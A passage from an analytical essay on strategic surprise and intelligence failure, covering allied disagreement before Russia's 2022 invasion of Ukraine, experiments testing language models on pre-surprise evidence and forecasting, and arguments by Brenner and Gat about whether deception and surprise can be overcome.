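A better test was whether Russia was preparing an excuse for war. *Pretexts for War and the Preinvasion Crisis in Ukraine* (Gurantz 2024) draws on the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow's distinction between crises in which a state threatens war to make its opponent back down and crises in which it has already chosen war and wants a justification. On 3 February, US officials said that Russia planned to film a fake massacre, with corpses and actors playing mourners. A bluffing government wants others to see its threat, and has much less use for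 a secret film that would justify carrying it out.

But the Americans did not reveal how they knew about the film. A government could apply this test only if it trusted the Americans or had its own evidence.

### Why allies disagreed

Governments disagreed partly because they held different intelligence. When Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, briefed NATO ambassadors in November, several asked for more proof. The Americans and British supplied some, but the Americans withheld much of the raw intelligence to protect their sources. General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the French defence staff, later said that allies had shared precise information the evening before the attack. This information persuaded French military intelligence, so fuller access might have persuaded it earlier.

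Governments also drew different conclusions from the same evidence. A German official told the Financial Times that Germany's intelligence assessment matched the American and British one, and that the question was how to interpret it. The Baltic states accepted Haines's briefing at the meeting where French and German officials doubted it. In Ukraine, Budanov said in November that his service's estimate of the timing was almost the same as the Americans', while Zelensky's inner circle still thought Putin was bluffing.

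These cases suggest that much of the disagreement was about how likely an invasion was to begin with. According to Burkhard, the French services thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. This was mirror-imaging, as in the American estimate on Cuba in 1962. Kahl, who was in Ukraine when the invasion began, said in 2023 that the British and Americans had been a little more courageous in their assessments.

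Zelensky's public statements don't reliably show what he believed, because he feared an economic panic and thought mobilizing might give Putin an excuse to attack. But he later told journalists that "we thought these were threats", so he seems to have genuinely doubted that Russia would invade. Ukrainian commanders expected the main attack in the east and thought the Russian troops north of Kyiv were a diversion, so Russia began the war with a twelve-to-one advantage in the north.

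Jones includes the Iraq failure among the reasons for doubting American claims, but the evidence that it was decisive is weak. Most of the senior French officials of 2022 had been far from power in 2003, and France had since relied on American and British intelligence against terrorism. More recent errors may have mattered too. The Americans had told allies to expect an attack around 16 February, and that day passed without one.

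Even moderate distrust can make secret intelligence much less persuasive. Suppose reliable agencies would report an invasion plan 90% of the time if an invasion were coming and 9% of the time if not, a likelihood ratio of 10. Now suppose an ally thinks there is a 50% chance that the agencies are unreliable and would report a plan 90% of the time either way. The ratio becomes:

0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 1.8

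The table shows how this affects two governments with different priors, assuming the visible build-up was four times as likely if an invasion was coming as if one was not.

| Government | Prior | After the visible build-up | After half-trusted reports | After fully trusted reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Finds an invasion plausible | 25% | 57% | 71% | 93% |
| Finds an invasion irrational | 5% | 17% | 28% | 68% |

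These figures are invented, but they show how a sceptical prior and a lack of trust can reinforce each other. If the second government had fully trusted the reports, it would have thought an invasion more likely than not. With half that trust, it could reasonably have continued to expect a bluff, given the same troops and claims.

### Whether Russia would attack and whether it would win quickly

Many of the doubters had good military reasons. In early February an adviser to Zelensky told the journalist Yaroslav Trofimov, "No way they would invade with so few men", according to Lawfare's review of Trofimov's book. The adviser was right that the force was too small to conquer Ukraine, but mistakenly assumed that Putin knew this too.

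Whether a leader attacks depends on the cost he expects, which may be very different from the actual cost. Suppose Putin was 80% likely to attack if he expected a quick victory and 5% likely if he expected a long war. An analyst who was sure that Putin expected a long war would put the chance of an attack at 5%. An analyst who thought either expectation equally likely would get:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5% = 42.5%

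The Americans had intelligence that Russia believed it could take Kyiv in 72 hours. However foolish that belief was, the intelligence would have brought the estimate close to 80% on these invented figures.

American officials largely shared Russia's optimism about its chances. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and his colleagues expected the Ukrainians to fight hard but thought Kyiv would eventually fall because Russia had more troops and weapons. This error may have made the invasion easier to predict, because anyone who expected Russia to win quickly could see why Putin would be tempted to invade.

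The blog Astral Codex Ten described a similar pattern among commentators. Edward Luttwak, a military strategist, argued that Russia would struggle to conquer Ukraine and therefore would not invade. Anatoly Karlin and Richard Hanania correctly predicted the invasion but expected little resistance. These are a few selected examples, so they don't prove that the pattern was common.

Analysts could expect an attack without expecting an easy victory. In Russia Matters' *Parsing the Evidence*, a review of expert opinion before the war, an analyst named Lee argued that Moscow probably thought escalation would do Russia less harm now than later, when Ukraine would be stronger. A leader who reasons this way may attack even if he expects heavy losses.

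In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, the military historians Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien called the expert forecasts of a quick Russian victory an analytic failure. They criticized the experts' certainty as well as their conclusion, and argued that pessimism about Ukraine had limited the military aid it received before the invasion. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) replies that wars are inherently hard to predict and that neither historian specializes in Russia.

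The experts' misjudgment was partly excusable. A contributor to War on the Rocks points out that Russia's initial plan ignored Russian doctrine and did not put a single commander in charge. Analysts who assumed that Russia would fight as its manuals prescribed were therefore forecasting a different campaign from the one it fought. Russian officers had also falsified reports about the state of their forces.

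There was public evidence that Ukrainians would resist. In a December 2021 poll reported by Slipchenko (2021) in the Kyiv Independent, 33% said they would take up arms against a large Russian attack, and half said they would resist in some way. People do not always do what they tell pollsters, but Ukraine had also been fighting Russian-backed forces in the east since 2014. This evidence was enough to make a rapid collapse uncertain.

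### What experts and forecasters said

Published opinion gives a rough idea of what a language model would have learned from its training text at the time. For *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*, Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues (2022) asked American scholars of international relations whether Russia would use new military force against Ukraine within a year. Of the 378 who answered between mid-December and the end of January, 56% said yes, 20% said no and 24% did not know. Even a small clash in the east would have counted as new force, so fewer probably expected a full invasion. By comparison, only 11% of those asked about Taiwan expected China to use force there.

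Other experts were more doubtful. Duke Today (2022) reported in February that a university panel expected neither war nor a quick solution.

Forecasting sites provide a more continuous record. On Metaculus, members of the public estimate the probability of future events, and the site combines their answers. The table shows their combined estimate of the chance that Russia would invade in 2022. The figure for 31 January comes from Astral Codex Ten and the others from Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022).

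| Date | Chance of invasion |
|---|---:|
| 12 December | 35% |
| 18 January | 52% |
| 31 January | 44% |
| 12 February | 65% |
| 19 February | 75% |
| 22 February | 89% |

The estimate fell in late January, although Metaculus describes it as rising steadily. Manifold, a smaller site, gave an invasion only a 36% chance on 14 February.

Ordinary people were about as worried as the specialists. In YouGov's *Daily Survey* (2022), taken in late January, 62% of American adults thought Russia was very or fairly likely to invade Ukraine within two years. In a European Council on Foreign Relations poll reported by Euronews (2022), majorities in six of seven EU countries expected an invasion that year. The questions differed too much for an exact comparison, but the public seems to have been closer to Washington's view than the French and German governments were.

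These forecasts were not independent of American intelligence. On 3 December the White House leaked a declassified document to The Washington Post, which reported that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. Thousands of later articles and forecasts could draw on that one assessment. Commercial satellite images independently confirmed the build-up but could not show what Putin intended.

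Most published opinion was wrong about how the war would go. The Cipher Brief names The Economist, Foreign Affairs, RAND and The New York Times among those that published confident but mistaken analysis. On the first day of the war, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Kyiv would fall by 1 April as high as 90%. A few days later, after seeing the Ukrainians fight, they still put it at 69%.

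### Which government a model would have resembled

These estimates are inferences about a model with training text and news up to early 2022 and no knowledge of the outcome. In late January it would probably have put the chance of a full invasion at 40% to 55%, close to the Metaculus crowd's forecast and roughly in line with Kahl's position that Russia was ready but had not decided. By mid-February it would probably have moved towards Washington's view, as the forecasters did. If asked how the war would go, it would very likely have made Washington's mistake from the start of predicting that Kyiv would fall within weeks.

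The secret intelligence would have greatly improved the first answer. By November, a model with the invasion plan, the intercepts and the reports about staged incidents could have judged an invasion more likely than not, and by mid-February it might have put the chance at 90%. It should also have distinguished a plan to invade from a decision to invade, as the CIA's reports did. A model used by the French government would have had only the summaries that Washington chose to share, so it would have had the same difficulty as French officials in judging how far to trust them.

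The same intelligence could have made the second answer worse. Although the Russian plan was good evidence of what Putin expected, it was poor evidence of what his army could do. A model asked for an overall assessment might have treated the 72-hour timetable as a forecast and repeated it with more confidence than the public text justified.

It would have helped to ask separately whether Russia would invade and how well its army would fight, because the same report can bear on the two questions differently. The discovery that Russian commanders had not seen their orders was, if anything, a reason to doubt an imminent attack, but it was also a reason to expect a badly prepared army if the attack came. A model asked only whether Russia would invade might have dismissed that report as noise.

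## Experiments that give models the evidence from before a surprise

Researchers can test directly what a language model would have concluded before a surprise attack by giving it the evidence and withholding the outcome. The Israeli researchers Itai Brun and Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler tried this with ChatGPT in 2023. They describe the work in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Yom Kippur War* and call it the first empirical study of GPT in intelligence. In June 2023, Coulthart, Keller and Young had published a trial of GPT-4 on an analyst's routine tasks, *What ChatGPT Can and Can’t Do for Intelligence*, but they did not replay a past surprise.

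### The 2023 simulations

Brun and Shwartz Altshuler ran three series of about ten simulations each. The first concerned Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the second the Egyptian and Syrian attack of 1973, and the third an invented missile launch from Syria at Israel in 2014. They set each series in an imaginary world without the real names of countries and organizations. They gave the model raw reports in stages and asked at each stage what the reports meant.

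Given the evidence from the eve of the 1973 war, the model judged that war was becoming more likely and recommended immediate defensive measures, but it did not predict war the next day. Its advice was closer to the Agranat Commission's later view, that the army should already have been mobilizing, than to military intelligence's estimate of "low probability".

The model also detected when the reports contradicted an expert's assessment, whether they were more alarming or more reassuring. When the reports became reassuring, it lowered its estimate even though the expert was still alarmed, so it was not simply predicting war whenever it read about troop movements.

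This is still weak evidence about 1973. A likelihood "on the rise" could mean a change from 1% to 3% or from 10% to 40%, which would justify very different mobilizations. The researchers also chose the reports knowing how the war had begun. They added irrelevant material in some runs, but the directorate's analysts had to pick out reports of the Soviet evacuation from everything else that arrived that week.

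Brun and Shwartz Altshuler compared the model to an analyst with several years of experience, while Coulthart and colleagues thought GPT-4's output resembled an entry-level analyst's first draft. Models have improved a lot since 2023, so a current one might do much better on the same file.

A newer model would not solve another problem, which is that the two Israeli researchers report no false-alarm rate. Suppose an attack comes in one month out of 50, and a model recommends defensive measures 90% of the time when one is coming. If it also recommends them in 30% of quiet months, the chance that any given alarm is real is:

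(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 6%

If it recommends them in only 5% of quiet months, the chance is about 27%. These figures are invented. Both models would have looked equally good on the file from October 1973, so someone would have to run them on the file from May 1973 and on Egypt's earlier exercises along the canal to tell them apart.

### Telling a model to forget

The researchers disguised the names to guard against hindsight leakage, in which information about the outcome from a model's training data contaminates the test. But a model trained on many accounts of the 1973 war might still identify it from the description of a confident army fighting two allied neighbours. The researchers varied some runs to check whether the model's training had covered the events, but they don't report the result.

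A simpler method would be to tell a model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The answers to 201 of the questions were known before any of the models' training ended, and the answers to the other 276 became known only after all the models had finished training. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. If the models could obey, they should have done about equally well on both sets.

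The researchers used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on questions whose answers they could have learned. It removed 33% in politics and geopolitics and 91% in business. The researchers suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress, and few events get more coverage than a surprise attack.

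The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers compared two models on the same questions from the last months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered those months, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training had ended that September, scored 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

A model's written reasoning does not reveal the problem. Models trained to reason at length had larger gaps between the two sets than other models, yet 98.8% of their reasoning contained no reference to later events. If such a model produced a careful argument from the October 1973 reports that war was coming, a reader could not tell how much of the conclusion came from the reports and how much from memory.

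### A war that began after training ended

Researchers can avoid this kind of leakage by testing models on events that happened after their training. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for such tests, requires that the model's knowledge end by the date of the forecast and that any search it runs return only material available by then.

Both conditions are easy to break. Developers state a training cutoff to warn users about outdated answers, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that the real cutoff may be a few months later. Only the model's release date is a firm limit. Searches can also reveal the answer. One of the 300 questions in *OracleProto* concerned a race in Monaco, and a report of the race was dated the last permitted day.

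*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) applied this approach to the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The researchers chose 11 points between 27 February and 6 March. At each point they gave five models the news that 12 outlets had published since the start of February, newest first and up to a fixed length. The collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787. The models answered 42 questions that later events could settle, and five broader ones that the researchers repeated at every point. Each model gave one answer each time a question was asked.

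On the eve of the war, the researchers asked whether the United States was likely to strike Iran, and separately whether it could put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. The models' probabilities, worked out from the published scores, were these:

| Model | American strikes | Sanctions or diplomacy first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80% | 60% |
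| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75% | 65% |

All five models correctly rated strikes as likely, but three also thought Washington would probably put sanctions or diplomacy first. A government can negotiate first and attack later, but the pairs of answers are still hard to reconcile. Omani mediators had reported significant progress in talks at Geneva, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave these reports much more weight when the question mentioned diplomacy.

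The researchers describe this as susceptibility to "diplomatic smokescreens". They offer no evidence that anyone arranged the talks to deceive Iran, so the result shows how models handle mixed signals rather than a planned deception. The models' answers to a broader question, how the crisis would end, are more worrying. Before the strikes, all five predicted a fairly quick and clean resolution and treated the American build-up mainly as a means of pressure. Stalin made the same mistake about Germany in 1941, as did most people who doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022.

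The correct forecast of strikes was also easier than it looks. The United States had openly assembled its largest force in the region since 2003, and one of the articles quoted a source who put the chance of military action at 90%, an estimate a model could have repeated.

Some later news seems to have entered the files despite the precautions. On 28 February the researchers asked whether Iran would retaliate. Claude answered that Iran had already struck American bases and that Mojtaba Khamenei had succeeded his father as supreme leader, a succession the study dates to 3 March. News sites often update a story without changing its original date, which may explain the leak. Claude's 95% forecast of retaliation was therefore partly a report of something that had already happened.

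Over all 42 questions, the models averaged 0.72 on this scale:

score = 1 − average distance between the forecast and the outcome

The models did best on economic effects, such as gas prices (0.79), and worst on whether the war would spread and on political signals (0.67 each). However, unlike the Brier score, this scale rewards overconfidence. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect to score 0.58 by giving that probability, but 0.70 by claiming to be certain.

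The models also raised false alarms. After strikes damaged the Iranian nuclear site at Natanz, they put the chance that Iran would withdraw from its non-proliferation commitments at 82% on average. Iran had not withdrawn by the study's cutoff in mid-March.

### Models trained only on old text

Another way to avoid hindsight leakage is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English text published between 1700 and 1913. Modern training examples would have brought in modern ideas, so they taught it to answer questions with responses built from the words of the old documents.

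They tested whether the cutoff had worked by measuring how surprising the model found short descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the description) ÷ length in bytes

Models with historical cutoffs had higher surprise scores for events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's scores stayed comparatively flat. The researchers also tested whether the models could recall the events.

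Modern text is hard to keep out of such models' training data, because libraries and scanning companies add notes to old books. Talkie-1930, a larger model that another team built from text published before 1931, still correctly identified the American president of 1936.

Date-limited models are also weak. TypewriterLM scored 43% on a standard set of easy science questions, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters, scored 77%. If a date-limited model missed a surprise attack, the cause might be its limited ability rather than the evidence. He, Lv and colleagues therefore say in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) that their own date-limited models, built with financial research in mind, give a conservative lower bound on how accurate forecasts can be.

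Models of this kind now exist for much of the relevant period. According to Luo and colleagues, one family has cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and a set of much smaller models has cutoffs between 1900 and 1963. The published tests cover general ability, knowledge of events and financial prediction. The obvious next experiment would be to give the Soviet file of 1941 to a model whose training text stopped that spring. It would be impressive if the model correctly warned of the German invasion, but failing to do so would prove little.

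### Whether the warnings were there

These experiments assume that the evidence on file was enough to justify a warning. The intelligence scholar James Wirtz has called this assumption the "First Law of Intelligence Failure". Kern, Gustafson and Hansen tested it in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures* (2026), using declassified State Department cables from 1973 to 1979, about 45,000 on Iran and about 16,000 on Afghanistan. A revolution overthrew the Shah of Iran in February 1979, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Both events are widely regarded as American intelligence failures.

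A language-processing model turned each cable into 1,024 numbers, so that cables with similar meanings had similar numbers. The researchers searched 90-day periods for cables unlike the others around them, to find isolated clues. They also looked for sudden month-to-month changes in the average meaning of the cables or in how widely the meanings varied, to find patterns that emerged only when analysts combined reports. They used the quieter years from 1973 to the mid-1970s for comparison.

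Unusual cables were slightly more frequent in the first half of the period and did not cluster before the crises. One from 1978 described reports that Ayatollah Khomeini, who would lead the revolution, was acquiring arms from Libya. But cables about Iranian student protests and labour unrest had also stood out in 1973 and 1976, and no revolution followed. Sudden changes in the overall reporting became more common as the crises approached, but they were no larger than earlier ones.

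Every case that Barton Whaley collected included some warning, but warnings are poor evidence of an attack if they also appear when no attack follows. A type of report that appears as often in quiet years as before a crisis has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it barely changes the odds of a crisis.

The study does not rule out that a current language model would have found something. The program measured how unusual a cable was, not how important, and one of its strongest signals from Afghanistan concerned the trade in dried apricots. A model asked what each cable implied for the Shah's survival could have ignored such signals. The researchers also used only diplomatic cables, not the secret reports that analysts would have had, and they admit that no clear date separates success from failure. The Soviet leadership decided on the invasion only in December 1979, so no earlier cable could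 have reported the decision.

### Forecasting records in 2026

Forecasting contests avoid most of these problems, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made and the questions include many events that never happen. By this test, AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. Scores vary so much between questions that luck could easily explain the difference. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points.

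Individual professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots together. A team of all 274 bots did far worse than the ten best and trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so simply adding more systems did not improve the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, on that separate test, leading models have probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

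Few forecasting contest questions involve an opponent trying to mislead the forecaster. Contests often ask questions like how many cars a company will deliver in a quarter. The company may want to impress investors, but it doesn't choose its deliveries to surprise the people predicting them. An attacker, by contrast, may choose the date, the place and the cover story because they make an attack seem unlikely to the victim.

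An opponent who knows a forecaster's estimates can exploit them, even if the forecaster has an excellent record. Suppose that, over many ordinary questions, events the forecaster calls 5% likely happen 5% of the time. If an opponent can learn which attacks the forecaster rates at 5% and picks one of those, the figure is no longer reliable. The Allies had a similar advantage in 1944, when they could read what German intelligence believed. A contest could test for this weakness by letting one team plant false reports and see the other team's forecasts.

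### Brenner's case that AI will not end surprise

Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, accepts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026) that AI will improve planning and short-term political forecasting. But he argues that it cannot be relied on for judgment and will not eliminate strategic surprise. He also gave his reasons in a shorter article in April 2026.

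He begins with missing and corrupted data. Some governments are hard to spy on, secrecy rules keep related information apart, and AI makes false material easier to produce. The cables study gives this some support, since it found no surge of clear warnings before either crisis. The difficulty varies, however. In the Iran war, news reports were enough to forecast the American strikes because the United States had built up its forces in public.

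His second reason is that systems trained on the past will predict that the past will repeat. The models in Li, Li and Zhou's study did not always do this. Iran had responded to American strikes in June 2025 with restraint, but several models argued that this precedent no longer applied because surviving that war had made Iran's leaders less afraid of another. That argument had already been published, and Claude cited an analysis that made it. A model can evidently reject a precedent when someone has already explained why it no longer applies. In September 1962, John McCone's doubts were confined to secret cables, so a model would have had to work out most of the explanation itself.

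Brenner also says that AI cannot open closed minds. One of his examples is President Trump, who was sure that Iran's rulers would fall before they could shut the Strait of Hormuz. After the first attacks on tankers, the models predicted that a government fighting for survival would disrupt the strait even if this hurt its own exports. By then the war had begun, and no experiment described here measured whether a leader would have accepted such a forecast. The simulations of 1973 tested only whether a model detected contradictions, not whether someone like Eli Zeira would have listened.

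The intelligence scholar Michael Handel argued that the riskier an attack seems, the less the victim expects it, which makes it less risky for the attacker. Brenner says that training a model to consider this paradox would not remove it. None of these experiments tests Brenner's claim, because none includes an opponent who adapts to the model's expectations. A government can still take cheap precautions against an attack it thinks unlikely.

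Brenner expects rival AI systems to disagree, and warns that a consensus within a government would make surprise more likely. In February 2026 the five models correctly agreed that American strikes were likely, but wrongly agreed that the crisis would end quickly and cleanly. Agreement was therefore a poor guide to accuracy, but these results do not show that it made surprise more likely.

Brenner's last argument is that the future is not yet settled, and that governments, unlike the weather, react to forecasts. A warning that leads a country to mobilize may deter the attack and then look like a false alarm. This is a good reason to think that no system can end surprise, but AI might still make surprise rarer or less damaging. Brenner sees value in improving predictions by even hours or days. Two more days would have let many of Israel's reservists reach the front in 1973.

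## What the cases share and which kinds of deception machines resist

Better analysis can save a government only if the evidence is available and someone will act on the result. The table shows where the main failure occurred in each of the seven cases. Its last column is inference about a model that had the victim's evidence but did not know the outcome.

| Case | Belief exploited | Type of deception | Main failure | What a model could have changed |
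|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbarossa, 1941 | Hitler would make demands before attacking | Misleading | Acceptance by Stalin | A higher estimate in the final week |
| Fortitude, 1944 | The main landing would come at Calais | Misleading | Collection, since Britain ran the agents | Earlier doubts about the agents |
| Ardennes, 1944 | Germany could only defend | Mostly concealment | Analysis | A warning of some attack, but probably not of its location |
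| Cuba, 1962 | Moscow would not risk missiles abroad | Misleading | Analysis | A number for the risk and a list of signs to look for |
| Egypt and Syria, 1973 | Egypt would not fight without better aircraft | Misleading | Analysis, with the dissent left out | A record of failing assumptions and of all six analysts' views |
| Curveball, 1999–2003 | Iraq was still making biological weapons | Private fabrication | Collection and analysis | A count of how many reports came from one man |
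| Ukraine, 2022 | Russia was bluffing | Misleading, but it failed with Washington | Acceptance in Kyiv, Paris and Berlin | Little without the secret intelligence |

These labels are rough, because most of the cases involved more than one failure. A model would probably have helped most in the Ardennes, Cuba and 1973, where the victim's own services had good evidence or a good argument but the official estimate discounted it. It would have helped less against Fortitude, because the British had written so much of the intelligence the Germans held.

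### Whether deception works by confirming beliefs

The usual lesson of such cases is Magruder's principle, that a deceiver does best by reinforcing what the victim already believes. Barbarossa, Fortitude and the 1973 war fit it well, because each attacker supplied evidence for a theory the victim already held.

The Ardennes case fits less well. Germany encouraged the Allied belief that it was preparing to defend the Rhine, but secrecy contributed more to the surprise. Even an Allied staff that expected an attack would have had trouble working out where and when it would come.

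No state backed Curveball. Dhami et al. (2019) note that confirmation bias is a popular explanation for the American misjudgement of Iraq. People with this bias rely more on evidence that supports their beliefs than on evidence that conflicts with them, and they change their minds too little when someone discredits the supporting evidence. An audience's beliefs can therefore make a false story more convincing even if the story's author never studied those beliefs.

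The invasion of Ukraine comes closest to a controlled comparison, since several governments faced the same Russian cover stories at the same time. The theory that Putin was bluffing persisted in Kyiv, Paris and Berlin but not in Washington, which had sources inside the Russian leadership. William Reese, in an essay in the volume by Daniel and colleagues, calls a source that the deceiver does not know about a "black channel". The deceiver cannot plan for it as they can for newspapers or satellites, and the victim may even use it to learn the plan behind the deception and turn that plan against the deceiver. Deception that confirms an existing belief seems to work best when the victim has no independent way to check that belief.

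These seven cases are also famous, which makes them a poor basis for a general rule. Skeffington's *Military Deception in Focus* examined a random sample of 40 historical battles and found deception in 30% to 53% of operations, whereas earlier estimates had exceeded 80%. The sample is small, but random selection avoids historians' preference for a good story.

Most successful deceptions confirm what the victim believes. People often draw too broad a lesson from this, since the cases do not show that most confirming evidence is deceptive.

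### Gat's claim that surprise always succeeds

The historian of war Azar Gat makes a much stronger claim in INSS's *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024). He lists 13 twentieth-century wars that began with an attempted surprise, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and by his count every attempt succeeded. The list includes Barbarossa and the 1973 war but not the other cases in the table, because they came in the middle of a war, involved no surprise attack or happened after 2000.

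Gat concludes that closed minds and groupthink cannot be the full explanation, because the victims differed in these respects but the result was always the same. This gives us less reason to hope that a better analyst, human or machine, would have changed the outcome.

A run of 13 successes is weaker evidence than it seems, because it could occur even if one attempt in five fails in the long run. At a true success rate of 80%, the chance of 13 successes in a row is 0.8¹³, or about 5.5%.

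The list also leaves out attacks that never happened. Suppose states planned 20 surprise attacks, the victims detected seven of the plans in time, and the attackers called those seven off. Historians would count 13 attempts and 13 successes, although the victims had detected 35% of the plans. May 1973 is a possible real example, since American officials thought diplomacy had averted an Egyptian attack.

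Gat replies to this objection that historians know the wars of the century too well to have missed failed attempts, and that unbroken success is astonishing even if attackers could wait for a good moment. But a cancelled attack leaves no war for historians to study, and an attacker who goes ahead only when the victim looks unready should succeed nearly every time.

Avner Barnea answered Gat in INSS's *Strategic Surprise* (2025) with cases in which intelligence agencies did give warning. Mossad told Israeli leaders a year ahead that the Shah of Iran would fall, and Israel stockpiled oil. The Shah's fall was not an attack at the start of a war, so it doesn't change Gat's count. Barnea argues more convincingly that officials should weigh an attack's potential harm as well as its probability, as in the calculations for mobilizing in 1973. By that test, Israel should have put its troops on the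 Gaza border on alert early on 7 October 2023, even though officials thought a Hamas attack unlikely.

In his reply, Gat says that no intelligence reform or method changed the result in any of his cases. His list cannot show whether they ever do, because if a method had led an attacker to give up, the case would not be on the list.

The two men disagree less about what to do. Gat treats Ukraine in 2022 as an exception, and suggests that Washington may have had a source high in the Russian leadership. He also denies that surprise has to be disastrous. In 1973 Israeli military intelligence wrongly thought Syria would not attack, but its reports on the Syrian build-up led the army to raise its strength on the Golan from 77 tanks to 177. A model that could not predict a war might still be useful if its reports accurately described the enemy's forces and what they could do.

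Gat's article also supplies a useful checklist. When troops gather openly on a border, the victim tends to explain them in one of four ways:

- The enemy is applying pressure, as Stalin believed in 1941 and the United States believed of Iraq in 1990.
- The enemy fears an attack, as Israel believed of Syria in 1973.
- The enemy is holding an exercise, as Israel believed of Egypt.
- The enemy's leaders are putting on a show for their own public or army.

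Each explanation is often correct. In every estimate, a model could compare all four with the possibility of an actual attack and list what each fails to explain.

### When the enemy has several plausible targets

Ambiguity-increasing deception aims to leave the defender guessing, and simple arithmetic shows why it pays. Suppose an attacker can strike any of *n* sites, the defender can protect only one, and the evidence makes all of them equally credible. Whichever site the defender chooses, the chance that the attacker finds an undefended one is:

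(*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

A defender who can guard only one of several equally likely sites has a 50% chance of guarding the wrong one with two sites, 80% with five and 90% with ten. A few credible threats therefore give the attacker most of the benefit, and the defender gains little from ruling out sites until few remain. Cutting ten sites to five lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, while cutting five to two lowers it by 30.

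The Allies used this method across Europe in 1944. According to Daniel and colleagues, Plan Bodyguard, the larger plan that included Fortitude, involved threats to Scandinavia, southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. The Germans found some threats more believable than others, but the threats helped keep forces in Norway and the Balkans that Germany needed in France.

Whether a machine helps depends on why the sites look alike. If the difference between them lies in a few dozen reports among many thousands, a model that reads everything may find it. If, for example, this raises the defender's chance of protecting the true target from 20% to 60%, the chance of surprise falls from 80% to 40%.

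If the evidence fits every site equally well, reading more of it doesn't help tell them apart. The likelihood ratio between any two sites is 1, so a perfect reasoner who started with five equally likely sites would still give each a probability of 20%. Only new evidence would help, preferably of something the attacker had the resources to do at only one site. A model could suggest what evidence to look for, but someone would have to collect it.

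Even a correct estimate can help the deceiver. This kind of deception is meant to make the defender wait for more information or spread forces thinly, and a commander who reads "five sites, equally likely" may do either. The estimate would be more useful if it also included the position from which a reserve could reach most of the sites in time.

AI may also make noise easier to produce, which would leave machines with more to sort through. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports American officials' view that the information environment is already much less transparent than it was and that AI will make it worse.

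### When the enemy encourages one wrong answer

To resist misleading deception, an adviser has to keep considering the neglected answer. Leading models are good at proposing such answers. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models the facts from 988 scientific studies, accident investigations, computer failures and company accounts, with the experts' conclusions removed, and asked them to suggest hypotheses worth investigating. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and its rankings closely matched those of human experts.

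Hypotheses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked above those drawn from the experts' reports. Nobody in these cases was trying to fool the investigators, but the result suggests that a model could have proposed the hypothesis "Sadat wants a limited war" in 1973.

Keeping the limited war on the list would have been harder than putting it there. A model that had learned the conception from the directorate's archive, or picked up the minister's opinion from the prompt, could have listed the limited war and then dismissed it for the usual reasons. That would have done harm by making the old belief seem to have passed an independent check.

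### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence services already have a procedure for keeping rival explanations in view, called *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), which Heuer developed. The analyst writes the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then judges, row by row, how well each item fits each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. Finally, the analyst checks which items the conclusion depends on and lists future events that would overturn it.

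Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, warn that the ordinary version can make analysts easier to deceive. It encourages them to ask what a piece of evidence suggests, but not how often the same evidence would appear if the suggestion were false. Their example is krypton gas, which might point to a secret nuclear programme. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so it proves little in a country full of pipelines. A government without a programme might also release some as a cheap way to frighten its neighbours.

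They recommend that analysts estimate how probable each item is if a hypothesis is true and if it is false, and that the list include the possibility of deception. The table below applies both changes to the German view of Normandy in late June 1944. Its percentages, which are invented, give the probability of each item under each hypothesis.

| | Attack on Calais still to come | No second attack, and no deception | No second attack, and we are being deceived |
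|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability beforehand | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Agents report an army waiting near Dover | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| The best agent's true warnings arrive too late | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| A division thought to be near Dover appears in Normandy | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Probability afterwards | 42% | 4% | 54% |

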